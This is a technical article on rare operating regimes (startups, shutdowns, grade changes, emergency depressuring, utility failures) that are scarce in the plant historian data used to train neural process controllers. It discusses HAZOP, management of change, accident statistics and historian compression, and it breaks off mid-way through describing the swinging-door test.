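# Plant operating regimes missing from the historian data used to train neural process controllers

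## Plant records, neural controllers and hazard studies

Chemical plants, refineries and paper mills run largely under automatic control. A database called the historian stores time-stamped records of what the control systems measure and do. Some engineers train a neural network on these records and let it set the valves, or set the targets for simpler controllers that set the valves. Such a network is called a neural process controller.

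Historian data come mostly from steady production, because a plant only occasionally starts up, shuts down, switches to another product or has an emergency. Each of these is an operating regime, a period of operation with its own equipment line-up, control objective, control modes and active protections. If a regime is rare, the training data contain few or no examples of it, and nobody can be sure what the network will do when it occurs. Process engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for problems in a plant. A team goes through the design section by section and asks how each one could depart from its intended operation. The central question is whether a HAZOP can also find gaps in the training data before a controller encounters them.

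### A reactor to think with

A continuous polymerisation reactor goes through nearly all of these regimes, and it can be dangerous. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) simulate a small one in *HOFLON*, a paper on controlling startups and product changes. The reactor is a stirred tank of one cubic metre that stays full. Solvent flows in at 80 kg an hour and monomer, the small molecule that links up into polymer, at 100 kg an hour, along with a trickle of initiator, a compound that breaks down when warm and starts the chains growing. Product leaves at the same rate as the feeds enter. The reaction is exothermic (it gives off heat), and a cooling jacket around the tank removes the heat. The controller adjusts the initiator feed (0 to 2.5 kg an hour) and the jacket temperature. At startup it must bring the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the reactor near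 350 K.

The reactor can run away because reaction rates rise exponentially with temperature, while the heat removed by the jacket rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between tank and jacket. With the activation energies that Durkin and colleagues use, a reactor at 360 K produces heat about 2.1 times as fast as one at 350 K, assuming that the radicals carrying the reaction settle quickly and the other concentrations have not yet changed. A jacket that was 20 K colder than the tank before the rise removes only 1.5 times as much heat after it. The shortfall in cooling then grows with every degree unless someone cuts the initiator or chills the jacket in time.

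That simulation neglects the gas phase, so its reactor has no flare line. A real unit would normally have one, a pipe to a burner through which operators can quickly get rid of the gas inventory (emergency depressuring). It would also make several grades, which are polymers with different specifications. To change grade, operators alter the feed composition, temperature and other conditions, and much of what the reactor makes during the change is off-specification. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulate startup and grade changes in both directions in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*.

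### Layers of control, and what the historian keeps

Take the reactor temperature. A thermocouple supplies the measurement, say 352 K. The setpoint is the value that the plant wants, 350 K. A basic controller computes an output, here a change in the jacket temperature, from the difference between the two. The commonest recipe is some version of

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt$$

where $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement and the gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ are numbers that an engineer tunes. The first term reacts to the error now, and the integral removes an error that persists. If a valve is already fully open, the integral would go on growing to no purpose, so engineers usually freeze it until the valve comes off its limit. Durkin and colleagues run their reactor with two such loops: the error in polymer concentration moves the initiator feed, and the error in temperature moves the jacket.

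A control loop sets its own output in automatic mode, but in manual mode the operator sets it and the controller's calculations do not affect the plant. This matters for training data because a recorded output of 40% may be either the controller's response or the operator's decision.

Supervisory control sits above the basic loops and changes their setpoints. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the same order, in which proportional-integral-derivative controllers (the formula above with a term for the error's rate of change) dominate the bottom layer and a scheduling layer above them picks setpoints for economic reasons. Operators watch over both layers and can override either. The safety instrumented system is separate and automatic, with its own logic and usually its own sensors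 and valves. If the reactor passes its high-temperature limit, this system stops the initiator and opens the valve to the flare, regardless of the other layers' commands.

A well-kept historian holds something from every layer:

| Layer | In the reactor | In the historian |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Thermocouple, flow meters, laboratory samples | Measurements with timestamps |
| Basic control loops | Temperature loop, polymer-concentration loop | Measurement, setpoint, output and mode of each loop |
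| Supervisory control | Program that picks setpoints for the current grade | The setpoints that the program writes, and whether it is switched on |
| Operator | Moves setpoints, puts loops in manual, starts a grade change | The resulting changes, seldom the reason for them |
| Safety instrumented system | High-temperature trip | Trip signals and valve positions, sometimes only in a separate event log |

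Skeirik's DuPont patent, *Computer neural network supervisory process control system and method*, describes the usual storage arrangement, in which sensor readings are compressed to save space, laboratory results are kept in full, and each value has a timestamp. Such records only partly capture the case in the table's fourth row. When an operator puts the initiator loop in manual and cuts the feed, the historian records the change of mode, the change of output and, a little later, a falling temperature, but not the reason, such as a pump that sounded wrong. If a site does not archive the mode, nobody can tell afterwards which changes operators made.

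### Three ways to train on the record

Training neural networks on historian data goes back to patents from about 1990, including Skeirik's. A related patent, *Historical database training method for neural networks*, covers building training sets by searching the database by timestamp. Its patent family was first published in February 1992. Both patents later passed from DuPont to Pavilion Technologies, which built neural controllers for industry.

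The simplest use of plant records is to train a network to copy the operator. Skeirik's patent describes a network that takes in the measurements an operator would consult and outputs a change of setpoint. The training targets are the changes operators actually made, which a program finds by comparing each setpoint with its value one interval earlier. Skeirik includes the intervals with no change because the network has to run at every interval, without advance information about whether a change is due, and the right output will often be zero. The patent also has a step that switches off the network's control when its error grows too large. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of imitation training behaviour cloning. It minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the record, which amounts to making the recorded action $a$ as probable as possible in the recorded state $s$, whether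 or not the action was a good one. Durkin and colleagues, in their paper on action correction, expect good results where the data cover the states well and the examples are of high quality, and poor results where the data are limited or the operators did badly.

In model predictive control the network predicts the plant, and an optimiser chooses the moves. Piche, Keeler and colleagues, in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, staff of Pavilion Technologies writing at the end of the 1990s, explain it with this objective:

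$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[(y_{t+i}-y^{*}_{t+i})^2+(u_{t+i}-u_{t+i-1})^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the predicted output, $y^{*}$ the desired output and $u$ the controller's input to the plant. At each sampling interval, the optimiser searches for the sequence of moves that minimises $J$ over the next $T$ intervals, within limits on the inputs and their rate of change. The controller sends only the first move to the plant. At the next interval it takes new measurements, updates the model and solves the problem again.

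Their neural network, trained on historical data, predicts only the steady state in which the plant would settle for a given set of inputs. A simple linear model, which normally comes from tests on the plant in one operating region, supplies the dynamics. The method combines the two by taking the gain (how far an output eventually moves per unit of input) from the network at the start and end of a setpoint change and interpolating between these values. On a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas with seven inputs and five outputs, some gains varied by a factor of ten or more over the operating range. The team trained the network on two years of history that included every product the reactor made, derived the dynamics from that history and from knowledge of the process, and ran no step tests. Piche and colleagues report that the average grade transition became 50% shorter and that the unscheduled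 shutdowns stopped. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they come from a real reactor where the controller had been running for two years.

Offline reinforcement learning goes further than copying. It looks for a better policy than the one in the log, with no trials on the plant. Each row needs a reward, a number that scores how things were going, and many of the methods train a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from action $a$ in state $s$. In *HOFLON* the arithmetic is simple. For each row, Durkin and colleagues add up the rewards that followed in the same run,

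$$G_k=\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,r_{k+j}$$

where $H$ is the length of the run and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. They fit the network to these sums. On the plant, an optimiser then searches at each step for the action with the highest $Q$, minus one penalty for large moves and another for actions unlike those in the record. The second penalty is there because the network's estimates are untrustworthy outside the training envelope, the region that the data cover densely enough for engineers to rely on the model. Other methods train a separate policy network, so that no search is necessary at run time.

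Their data come from 100 simulated startups of 100 hours each, with randomly altered loop gains and a row every 30 minutes, for a total of 20,000 rows. No plant's historian contains data like these, since a real unit might not start up 100 times in its life. Bloor and colleagues do list several applications that used real plant records, including a distillation column whose controller learned first from historical operation and was then tuned further on the plant itself.

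To compare the training rows, suppose that at 12:00, in the middle of a startup, the reactor is at 346.5 K with 60 kg of polymer per cubic metre, an initiator feed of 1.5 kg an hour and a jacket at 330 K. The operator raises the initiator to 1.6. At 12:30 the reactor is at 347 K with 64 kg of polymer per cubic metre. (All the figures here are invented.)

| Use of the network | What goes in | What training asks for |
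|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The state at 12:00 | The operator's move: initiator +0.1 kg/h, jacket unchanged |
| Prediction, one step ahead | The state at 12:00, initiator 1.6 kg/h, jacket 330 K | The state at 12:30: 347 K, 64 kg/m³ |
| Prediction, steady state | A settled period: initiator 2.0 kg/h, jacket 338 K | Settled values: 350 K, 100 kg/m³ |
| Offline reinforcement learning | The state at 12:00, the same action, reward −0.16, the state at 12:30 | The value of that action, in future reward |

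The reward in the last row is minus the squared distance from target, after dividing each variable by its target: $-(0.60-1)^2-(0.99-1)^2$. The full reward in *HOFLON* also includes terms that reward progress towards the target and penalise abrupt moves. The half-hour from 12:00 cannot be used to train a steady-state network because the reactor has not settled, so a plant could log many startups without adding any rows to that network's training data.

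### One row of a HAZOP

The chemical company ICI laid the basis of the HAZOP in 1963, according to Rausand's lecture slides *HAZOP* (2005). A team that includes process, instrument and safety engineers divides the plant into sections and picks a point in one of them, called a node. It writes down the design intent, which is what the process should be doing at that node. Then it combines guide words with process parameters. The basic guide words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, with early, late, before and after for timing. Combining "more" with "temperature" gives the deviation "more temperature", and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what safeguards are in place.

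A row for the reactor might look like this. Rausand lists cooling water failure and defective control among the causes of this deviation, and the rest of the row is illustrative.

| Worksheet entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Section of plant | Reactor and cooling jacket |
| Intended operation | Hold the contents at 350 K by removing the heat of reaction |
| Guide word and parameter | More, temperature |
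| Deviation | Reactor hotter than intended |
| Causes | Cooling water failure; defective control, such as a controller that raises the initiator feed faster than the jacket can follow |
| Consequences | Faster reaction, more heat, runaway, rising pressure, possible rupture of the vessel |
| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm; safety instrumented system that stops the initiator and opens the valve to the flare |
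| Action | Check that the flare valve can pass the gas from a runaway at the highest initiator feed |

Rausand lists defective control among the causes in such a worksheet, and he also counts an automatic control system that compensates for a deviation as one kind of safeguard. When the neural controller is the cause in a row, the team cannot sensibly credit it as the safeguard in the same row. "Defective" also describes a network poorly. Unlike a stuck valve or a failed transmitter, a network can work exactly as designed and still make the wrong move because its training data held nothing like the present situation.

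### Installing and retraining a controller

Plants change after the HAZOP is over, and each change should first go through a formal review called management of change. In the United States, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, employers must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that need altering, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. They must also inform and train the people it affects before the process restarts. Airhart (2019) notes in *Managing Process Changes* that Britain's major-hazard rules and the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk programme also require written procedures.

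Installing a neural controller on a covered process clearly counts as a change under the OSHA rule, because it alters the technology and usually the operating procedures. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook excerpt, lists control systems among the things that plants inevitably modify and cites the OSHA rule when discussing these changes.

It is less clear whether retraining counts as a change that needs review. OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification, and its rule doesn't mention software or learned models. The case for exempting a retrained network because its inputs, outputs and hardware are the same looks weak. A new pump of the same model has the same performance curve as the old one, but weights fitted to a different period of plant history can produce a different control move in the same state, and a specification that covers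 only inputs and outputs cannot rule that out. Routine hazard analysis will not catch the difference either, since OSHA requires revalidation only every five years and a site may retrain far more often. Skeirik's network keeps retraining online as operators adjust its setpoints. No committee could review every new set of weights, so the review would have to cover the data the retraining procedure may use and the tests a new network must pass before it controls the plant.

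## The operating regimes that occur rarely

### What makes a regime

Four things define an operating regime. The line-up is the equipment in service and the positions of the valves connecting it. The control objective is what the plant should be doing now, such as holding 350 K, reaching 350 K, or losing pressure as fast as the flare allows. The control modes are the settings of the loops (automatic or manual) and the supervisory program (on or off). The active protections are the trips currently enabled and any interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds. A plant enters a new regime when a change in one of these four alters which control moves are right.

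One set of readings can belong to several regimes, so ranges of measured values can't reliably define them, although ranges would be easier to use because the historian already holds the values. For example, an engineer could call everything between 348 K and 352 K steady production, but the polymerisation reactor could show 350 K, 100 kg of polymer per cubic metre, an initiator feed of 2.0 kg an hour and a jacket at 338 K in more than one regime.

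| Situation behind the readings | What differs from steady production | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| Steady production | Nothing | Leave everything alone |
| The jacket's cooling pump stopped a few seconds ago | Line-up | Stop the initiator |
| A change to a grade made at 340 K starts now | Objective | Start lowering the temperature |
| An operator is dosing initiator by hand | Control modes | None, because the operator has the valve |
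| A technician has bypassed the high-temperature trip to test it | Protections | Hold still, and make no move that heats the reactor |

A network that takes in only these four readings must produce the same move in all five rows.

In *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, Clarke (2022), a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, describes a 2013 explosion at the Williams olefins plant in Louisiana. A distillation column there had two reboilers, heat exchangers that boil the liquid at its base. One had run for 16 months while the other was isolated, and propane had got into the isolated one. Investigators inferred from a jump in hot-water flow that someone had opened the water to the idle reboiler. Its propane valves were shut, so the heated liquid had no room to expand, and the reboiler burst three minutes later, killing two people. Opening the water is routine when the propane valves are open,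 and nobody could have told from the water flow whether they were.

Clarke's other main case, at Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, involved a bypassed protection. A worker who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to its neighbour by mistake and opened the bottom valve. This would have been correct for the reactor being cleaned, but the neighbour was in the middle of a batch. An interlock should have kept the valve shut when the pressure was above 69 kPa, but someone had used the plant's built-in emergency bypass. Five people died.

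A regime also differs from a steady state, a disturbance and a fault. A steady state means the measured values have stopped changing. Production can have dozens of steady states, one for each set of setpoints, and a startup can contain one too, if operators hold the temperature for an hour to let the steel warm through. A disturbance comes from outside, and the loops correct for it without changing modes, as the temperature loop does when rain chills the cooling water. A fault is something broken, such as a thermocouple that reads 5 K high. A plant can run for weeks with a fault like that and remain in steady production. But if the jacket pump fails, the equipment in service and the right control moves both change, so the fault starts a new regime.

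Most of the rare regimes are transient operations, a term with a narrower and a wider meaning. Vaughen's *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (2020) uses it for the passage from one operating state to another and concentrates on startups and shutdowns. In *Tame Your Transient Operations* (Chemical Processing, 2010), Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil include any infrequent or abnormal operation, such as running with a major pump out of service or making an unusual grade. The wider meaning suits training data better, because a plant can run steadily for days in a configuration it has never used before.

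### Startup and shutdown

When a startup begins, the reactor holds solvent with no reaction under way, so the jacket has to heat it. Once operators feed monomer and initiator, the reaction gives off heat and the jacket has to cool the reactor. The liquid thickens as polymer builds up, which slows heat transfer through the wall. Operators often keep the temperature loop in manual until the reactor is near its target, because the loop is tuned for production. The concentration loop cannot work until there is polymer. Flow starts at zero, so a low-flow trip would stop every startup unless someone bypasses it or the logic includes a timed override.

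During rare operating regimes, a process variable can move outside the range its instrument measures. At BP's Texas City refinery, where the isomerisation unit exploded during a startup in 2005, operators routinely filled the column past the upper tap of its level transmitter and past the switch meant to warn of a very high level (Bridges and Marshall, 2016, *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*). Above the upper tap, the recorded level no longer shows how full the column is. Bridges and Marshall also give bypassed or weakened safeguards as one reason why non-normal operation is dangerous. In 1993, workers at an Ashland Oil refinery in Kentucky bypassed a heater's safety shutdown features while relighting it after a two-week maintenance shutdown. Fuel gas had collected inside, and the heater exploded.

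A small unit may start up several times a year, and a large continuous one only once in several years. Ostrowski and Keim point out that better reliability and longer gaps between maintenance shutdowns leave operators less familiar with startups, and the same trend leaves fewer startups in the historian. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* separates startup after a normal shutdown from startup after a maintenance project, an unscheduled shutdown or an emergency. Vaughen counts ten startup and shutdown modes in all, so three startups in a record could easily be of three different kinds.

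A digest from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, defines a shutdown as a startup in reverse. The steps are reversed, but a plant that is shutting down still holds hot, reactive material. Operators usually ramp the feeds down by hand, and flows fall to zero, below the range where the meters are accurate. Low-flow and low-temperature trips have to be bypassed or ignored. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Mississippi exploded after being shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, still inside. Staff thought the column was isolated and in standby, but steam was leaking through manual valves and heating the contents until they decomposed.

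Some vessels are used only in these regimes. BP Amoco's plant in Augusta, Georgia, had a catch tank for partly reacted plastic that the reactor produced during startups and shutdowns. A failed startup in 2001 sent an unusually large amount there. The plastic kept decomposing, foamed into the connecting pipes and blocked the vent. When workers tried to open the tank twelve hours after the attempt, the cover blew off and three of them died. Production data from such a plant contain no information about how a full catch tank behaves, however long the record.

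Every startup except the first follows a shutdown, but many shutdowns are trips, in which the safety instrumented system shuts the plant down in seconds instead of the hours operators would take.

### Grade changes and feed switches

A grade change alters the properties of the material in the reactor and can alter the process gains too, as on the Chevron reactor that Piche and colleagues controlled. Most basic loops stay in automatic while operators, or a program, step the setpoints through a recipe. The quality loop often does not, because its measurements are less reliable during the change. A laboratory result describes polymer that left the reactor an hour or more ago, and engineers may have calibrated an online analyser for only one grade, so its readings can look normal but be wrong. Trips generally stay active. Some plants change grade several times a week and others a few times a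 year.

A feed switch changes the raw material but not the product. In a refinery, operators move from one tank of crude oil to another, and a heavier crude needs more furnace heat and sends more liquid to the bottom of the distillation column. The control loops usually stay in automatic, perhaps with one or two product flows in manual while the boundary between the crudes passes through. The switch is only a disturbance if the loops can absorb the new feed, but it is a new regime if operators have to bring in another heat exchanger or give up one product to save another.

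A change of feed can cause measurement errors that nobody notices. An orifice meter infers flow from the pressure drop across a plate, using a calibration based on an assumed density. If the new feed is 10% less dense, the true volume flow is $1/\sqrt{0.9} = 1.054$ times the reading. The meter reads about 5% low, with no alarm and every protection still in service. A refinery that buys crude on the open market may switch feeds every few days, while a chemical plant with one supplier may rarely switch.

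### Emergency depressuring

Some units never depressure in an emergency, and others do so a few times in a decade. When a fire, a leak or a runaway reaction threatens a vessel, the safety system or an operator opens a valve to the flare. As the pressure drops, liquid in the vessel boils and cools, sometimes below the range of the temperature transmitter, and the bubbles make level readings unreliable. Feed flows go to zero. The safety system has overridden the basic control loops on some valves, while the loops still control others. If the pressure loop remains in automatic, it will close its own vent valve because the pressure is below setpoint, which works against the depressuring. Low-pressure and low-flow trips have either acted already or need a bypass.

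The usual reference for how fast the pressure should fall is API Standard 521, *Pressure-relieving and Depressuring Systems*, from the American Petroleum Institute. GlobalSpec lists the 2020 edition as current. Engineers often quote a single rule, that the pressure should fall to half or to 6.9 bar gauge, whichever is lower, within 15 minutes. But the 2007 wording, as a post in the forum thread *API 521 depressuring rules* quotes it, contains two separate targets. For a vessel exposed to a pool fire, designers generally reduce the pressure to 50% of the vessel's design pressure in about 15 minutes. To limit the consequences of a leak, they commonly consider reducing it to 690 kPa gauge (100 psi). According to the same post, the 1997 edition combined the two. In another forum thread, *How to dump to 50% of vessel's design pressure*, seuenergy quotes a later version, apparently the 2020 edition,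 that also gives the 50% and the 15 minutes.

The choice between the two depressurisation targets affects both the equipment and the data. For a gas vessel with a design pressure of 40 bar gauge that operates at 30, the fire target is 20 bar after 15 minutes, and the combined rule gives 6.9. With choked flow through a fixed opening and a constant temperature, pressure falls exponentially, and the lower target needs an opening about 3.5 times as large. *Emergency Depressurisation* (Milne and Talbert, 2019) gives the combined rule with half the operating pressure instead of half the design pressure, which would change the 20 bar figure to 15 for this vessel.

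Milne and Talbert mainly object that the 15-minute criterion is based on a one-inch-thick carbon steel vessel in a pool fire. For other vessels, users of API 521 may apply the criterion anyway, choose another or do specific calculations. Jet fires heat steel faster than pool fires do, and in Milne and Talbert's study of an offshore installation, one separator failed in less than 15 minutes under a small jet fire. For a runaway reaction, the calculation has to start from the heat of reaction instead of a fire. Two plants with similar equipment can therefore have quite different depressuring curves, which is a reason to be careful about using one plant's data for another.

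### Losing power, cooling water or instrument air

A power dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop pumps while the control computers keep running on batteries. The measurements stay good, but the loops are moving valves on lines with no flow. Operators put the loops in manual so they don't drive their valves fully open, then restart the motors in sequence with low-flow trips bypassed, as in a startup.

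An upset can continue long after its cause is gone. CSB's *Management of Change*, a bulletin on two accidents in 1998, describes a power outage at a refinery coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. Power came back after 2 hours, but steam took another 10 hours. By then, the tarry oil in the pipe to a half-filled drum had cooled and begun to solidify, and the operators could not inject steam by the normal route. The original fault was over, but the plant was in a condition that none of its usual operating regimes covered.

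Bridges and Marshall work through a refinery's written procedure for loss of cooling water in an alkylation unit, which makes petrol components in two reactors. Step 2 was to shut off the olefin feed to both reactors, because feed without cooling can cause a runaway reaction, and step 3 was to stop the feed pump. In practice the operators did step 3 first, because closing valves against a running pump can damage its seal and start a fire. The procedure also left out a bypass valve around the feed valve, and the flow meter was probably not sensitive enough to show a leak through it. Data from such an event would reflect the crew's habits more than the written procedure, and might show zero feed flow while feed was still leaking into the reactors.

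A site may see several power dips a year, but most will go years without a complete loss of cooling water or instrument air, the compressed air that moves control valves. When instrument air fails, a spring drives each valve to a preset position, typically shut for fuel and open for cooling water. The controller's output to a shut fuel valve may still read 40%. If those historian rows aren't marked, a network trained on them will learn that an output of 40% gives no flow.

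### Three borderline cases

The definition should handle cases it was not built around, such as a hot restart after a trip. In a hot restart, operators bring the reactor back while it is still full and warm, with unreacted monomer and perhaps some initiator inside. This is a separate regime from steady production because several loops are in manual, some trips are bypassed, and the objective is to return to production without a surge of heat from the leftover monomer. It is also separate from a cold startup because the vessel starts full. The reactor's temperature may be within the production range from the first minute, so a rule based on ranges would misclassify the restart as steady production. Clarke lists hot restart as a separate procedure on which plants should test their operators every year.

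Half-load running is harder to classify. If operators halve the feeds by shutting down one of two parallel pumps or opening a recycle line, the line-up changes, so this counts as a new regime under the definition. If they halve both feed rates without changing the line-up, none of the definition's four elements changes, so this does not count as a new regime. But the material now spends twice as long in the tank, so the reactor responds differently, and a network trained only at full load has no data on that response. A numerical comparison with the training data would detect the difference.

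Whether a grade never made before counts as a new regime depends on what "objective" means. If every new setpoint is a new objective, there are too many regimes for the term to be useful. It seems better to treat a new grade as ordinary production at an unfamiliar point if it uses the same catalyst and feeds, and as a new regime if it needs a new catalyst or another feed line. Ostrowski and Keim would include unusual grades in the hazard study either way. Anyone checking training data should also account for both kinds, because the record has no examples of either.

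### Counting rows and episodes

A hypothetical plant has logged one row a minute for five years, or 2,628,000 rows. In that time it had three startups of 72 hours each, weekly grade changes of 4 hours each, and two depressurings of 15 minutes each. An episode is one complete occurrence of a regime. The last column of the table gives the chance that the record contains no example of an event that happens in one episode out of five, such as a sticking feed valve, if episodes are independent.

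| Regime | Episodes | Rows | Share of rows | Chance of missing a one-in-five event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade change | 260 | 62,400 | 2.4% | Practically nil |
| Startup | 3 | 12,960 | 0.49% | 51% |
| Emergency depressuring | 2 | 30 | 0.001% | 64% |

Nearly 13,000 rows of startup look like plenty, but they come from three startups. Within one startup the crew, the weather, the batch of initiator and the order of the steps hardly vary, so row 2,000 adds little to row 1,999. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with

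$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $m$ the number of rows in each episode and $\rho$ the share of the total variation that lies between episodes. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 12,960 startup rows are worth about 30 independent ones for estimating an average. Logging every second would give 777,600 rows, and they would still be worth 30. The ceiling is the number of episodes divided by $\rho$, and the only way to raise it is to record more startups.

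That formula applies to averages, and rows are more informative in some other uses. A model that predicts how the reactor warms when the jacket warms can learn a good deal from a single startup, provided that the jacket temperature moved up and down enough. It cannot learn the effect of anything that stayed fixed throughout. An engineer who tests a startup model on randomly chosen rows will miss this, because neighbouring minutes of the same startup end up in both the training and test sets. Testing on a whole startup held out of training is a fairer check, though with three startups it leaves only two for training.

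A plant with six grades has 30 possible changes from one grade to another, so the 260 grade changes average fewer than nine episodes of each. In practice, schedulers run grades in a fixed order to limit waste, so some changes appear dozens of times and others never.

Training on the average error over all rows makes the imbalance worse. The depressurings account for one row in 87,600. If the network's squared error on them were a thousand times its typical value, the average would rise by only about 1%.

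### Accident shares by operating mode

The most quoted statistic in this area is that plants spend less than 10% of their time in transient operations but have more than 50% of their process safety incidents then. Ostrowski and Keim stated it in a 2010 article introducing a HAZOP method that their company uses. Their only source is a three-part 1998 article by I. M. Duguid in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which covered 500 incidents collected in 1996, according to LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, an analyst's blog post. The CSB repeated the 50% figure in its digest, crediting a 2010 study of the refining industry, which is Ostrowski and Keim's article. Trade coverage such as Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated it in the same form, so all these citations trace back to Duguid's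 article.

Duguid later doubled his database. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) covers 1,000 incidents, and the plant was outside normal operation in 45% of them. This is a little lower than the famous figure, but the share was fairly stable over time, at 50% in the 1970s, 47% in the 1980s and 42% in the 1990s.

Bridges and Marshall report that 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened in non-routine operation, but no whole number out of 47 comes to 69%. The list of accidents is in an earlier paper, Bridges and Clark's *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (2011), which gives 31 out of 47, or 66%. Bridges and Clark call the list a random selection without explaining how they drew it, and their consultancy sells the kind of hazard study that the figure supports. The percentage also depends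 on how accidents are classified. Bridges and Clark put the First Chemical explosion under normal operation, while the CSB included it in its digest on startups and shutdowns.

To compare such figures, divide the accident rate in transient operation by the rate in the rest of the time:

$$RR=\frac{s/t}{(1-s)/(1-t)}$$

where $s$ is the share of accidents in transient operation and $t$ the share of time. Ostrowski and Keim's numbers give $(0.5/0.1)/(0.5/0.9)=9$, and since theirs are "more than" and "less than", 9 is a minimum. For Bridges and Marshall, with $t$ at 5%, the result is about 42, in the middle of the "30 to 50 times" that they claim.

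| Source of the accident share | $s$ | $t$ | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrowski and Keim | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| Duguid, 2008 count | 45% | 10% (assumed) | 7 |
| Bridges and Marshall | 69% | 5% | 42 |
| Bridges and Marshall, longer time | 69% | 10% (assumed) | 20 |
| Bridges and Clark, their own list | 66% | 5% | 37 |

The result depends heavily on $t$, which nobody in this chain appears to have measured. Bridges and Marshall's 5% is also the wrong quantity, because it is the share of time that a typical continuous plant spends shut down, while their non-routine accidents include those during maintenance on running units, which happens in the other 95%.

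The CSB's digest also reports that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than during normal operation. The figure comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which took it from the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan's 1992 review of large property losses. The CSB writes that a majority of incidents happen during startup, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of five. If that factor compares rates per hour, plants would have to spend a sixth of their time, or two months a year, starting up for startups to account for half of the incidents. If it compares counts, startup incidents should outnumber those in normal operation five to one, yet Bridges and Clark list 13 accidents in startup and 16 in normal operation. *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures*, a course description by the engineers' institute AIChE, puts 45% of major accidents in startup, compared with 28% on Bridges and Clark's list, and cites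 only "industry data" as its source.

Insurers' data are a useful check because they come from claims. Clarke reports a 2016 analysis by the Lloyd's Market Association of large losses in onshore oil, gas and petrochemicals. Operational failures were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those occurred in transient operations, with startup by far the most common trigger. Operational failures during transient operations therefore caused 36% of all the losses. If transient operations take 10% of the time and every other loss happened outside them, an hour of transient operation is about 5 times as dangerous as an hour of production. This is the lowest of the estimates of relative risk, and probably the most reliable.

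Not all of these accidents are relevant to a controller. Of the 31 non-routine accidents on Bridges and Clark's list, 11 happened during maintenance, where the danger usually comes from people opening or working on equipment, and 4 during non-routine batch work. The other 16, about a third of all 47 accidents on the list, happened during startups and shutdowns, when a controller's moves could plausibly make things better or worse. The list has no category for grade changes or feed switches, so an accident during either would probably appear under normal operation. A 2004 refinery explosion that happened while operators were switching pumps is listed there.

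## How a regime comes to be missing from the record

A plant may have started up a dozen times and still have no usable startup in its training data. An engineer has to work out how such a gap arose before trying to fill it. For example, giving startup rows more weight in training does nothing if a data-cleaning script has deleted them. A regime can be missing in six ways.

| Why the regime is missing | Example from the polymerisation reactor | Remedy |
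|---|---|---|
| It never happened | No emergency depressuring in five years | Simulate it, or keep the controller out of it |
| The historian recorded it badly | A pressure spike that fell between one-minute samples | Sample faster and compress less before the next one |
| Somebody deleted it | A script removed the startups as outliers | Go back to the raw record and label the rows |
| Production rows outweigh it | One row in a thousand | Weight the rows, and report the error for each regime |
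| The recorded moves were poor | The operator cut the initiator ten minutes late | Get the right move from another source |
| A trip ended it early | The safety system stopped the initiator at 365 K | Mark the episode as cut short, and estimate the rest |

### Regimes that never happened

Five years without a depressuring are weak evidence that none is coming. If depressurings happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty record leaves open at 95% confidence:

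$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

By the rule of three, if a record of $T$ years contains no depressurings, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about $3/T$ a year. With $T$ at five years, the limit is 0.6 a year, or one depressuring every 20 months. At that rate, a controller would have a 45% chance of encountering one in its first year. The true rate may be far lower, but ruling out more than one a decade would take 30 years without a depressuring, counting only the years since the last major change to the unit. Pooling five-year records from ten similar units, all without a depressuring, lowers the limit to 0.06 a year, provided the units really are alike.

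### What sampling and compression remove

Many plants still record only one value a minute, too few to analyse how a process responds, according to automation engineer George Buckbee in McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros*. In a runaway, a hydrocracker's bed temperature can rise by 50°C or more a minute, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). At that recording rate, the whole event may fill only a handful of rows.

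Most historians also compress what they sample. The widely used PI historian does this in two stages. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* describes the first, a filter at the interface that ignores any value within a set distance of the last one it reported. When a value falls outside that band, the interface sends both that value and the one just before it. A typical band is 1% of the instrument's span, according to AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin*.

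The values that get through then undergo the swinging-door test, which AVEVA's *Compression testing* describes. The test uses the last archived value $A$, the latest value $S$ (called the snapshot), a newly arrived value $N$ and a permitted deviation $D$.

1. The software draws lines from $A$ to the points $S+D$ and $S-D$. Their slopes are the upper and lower limits.
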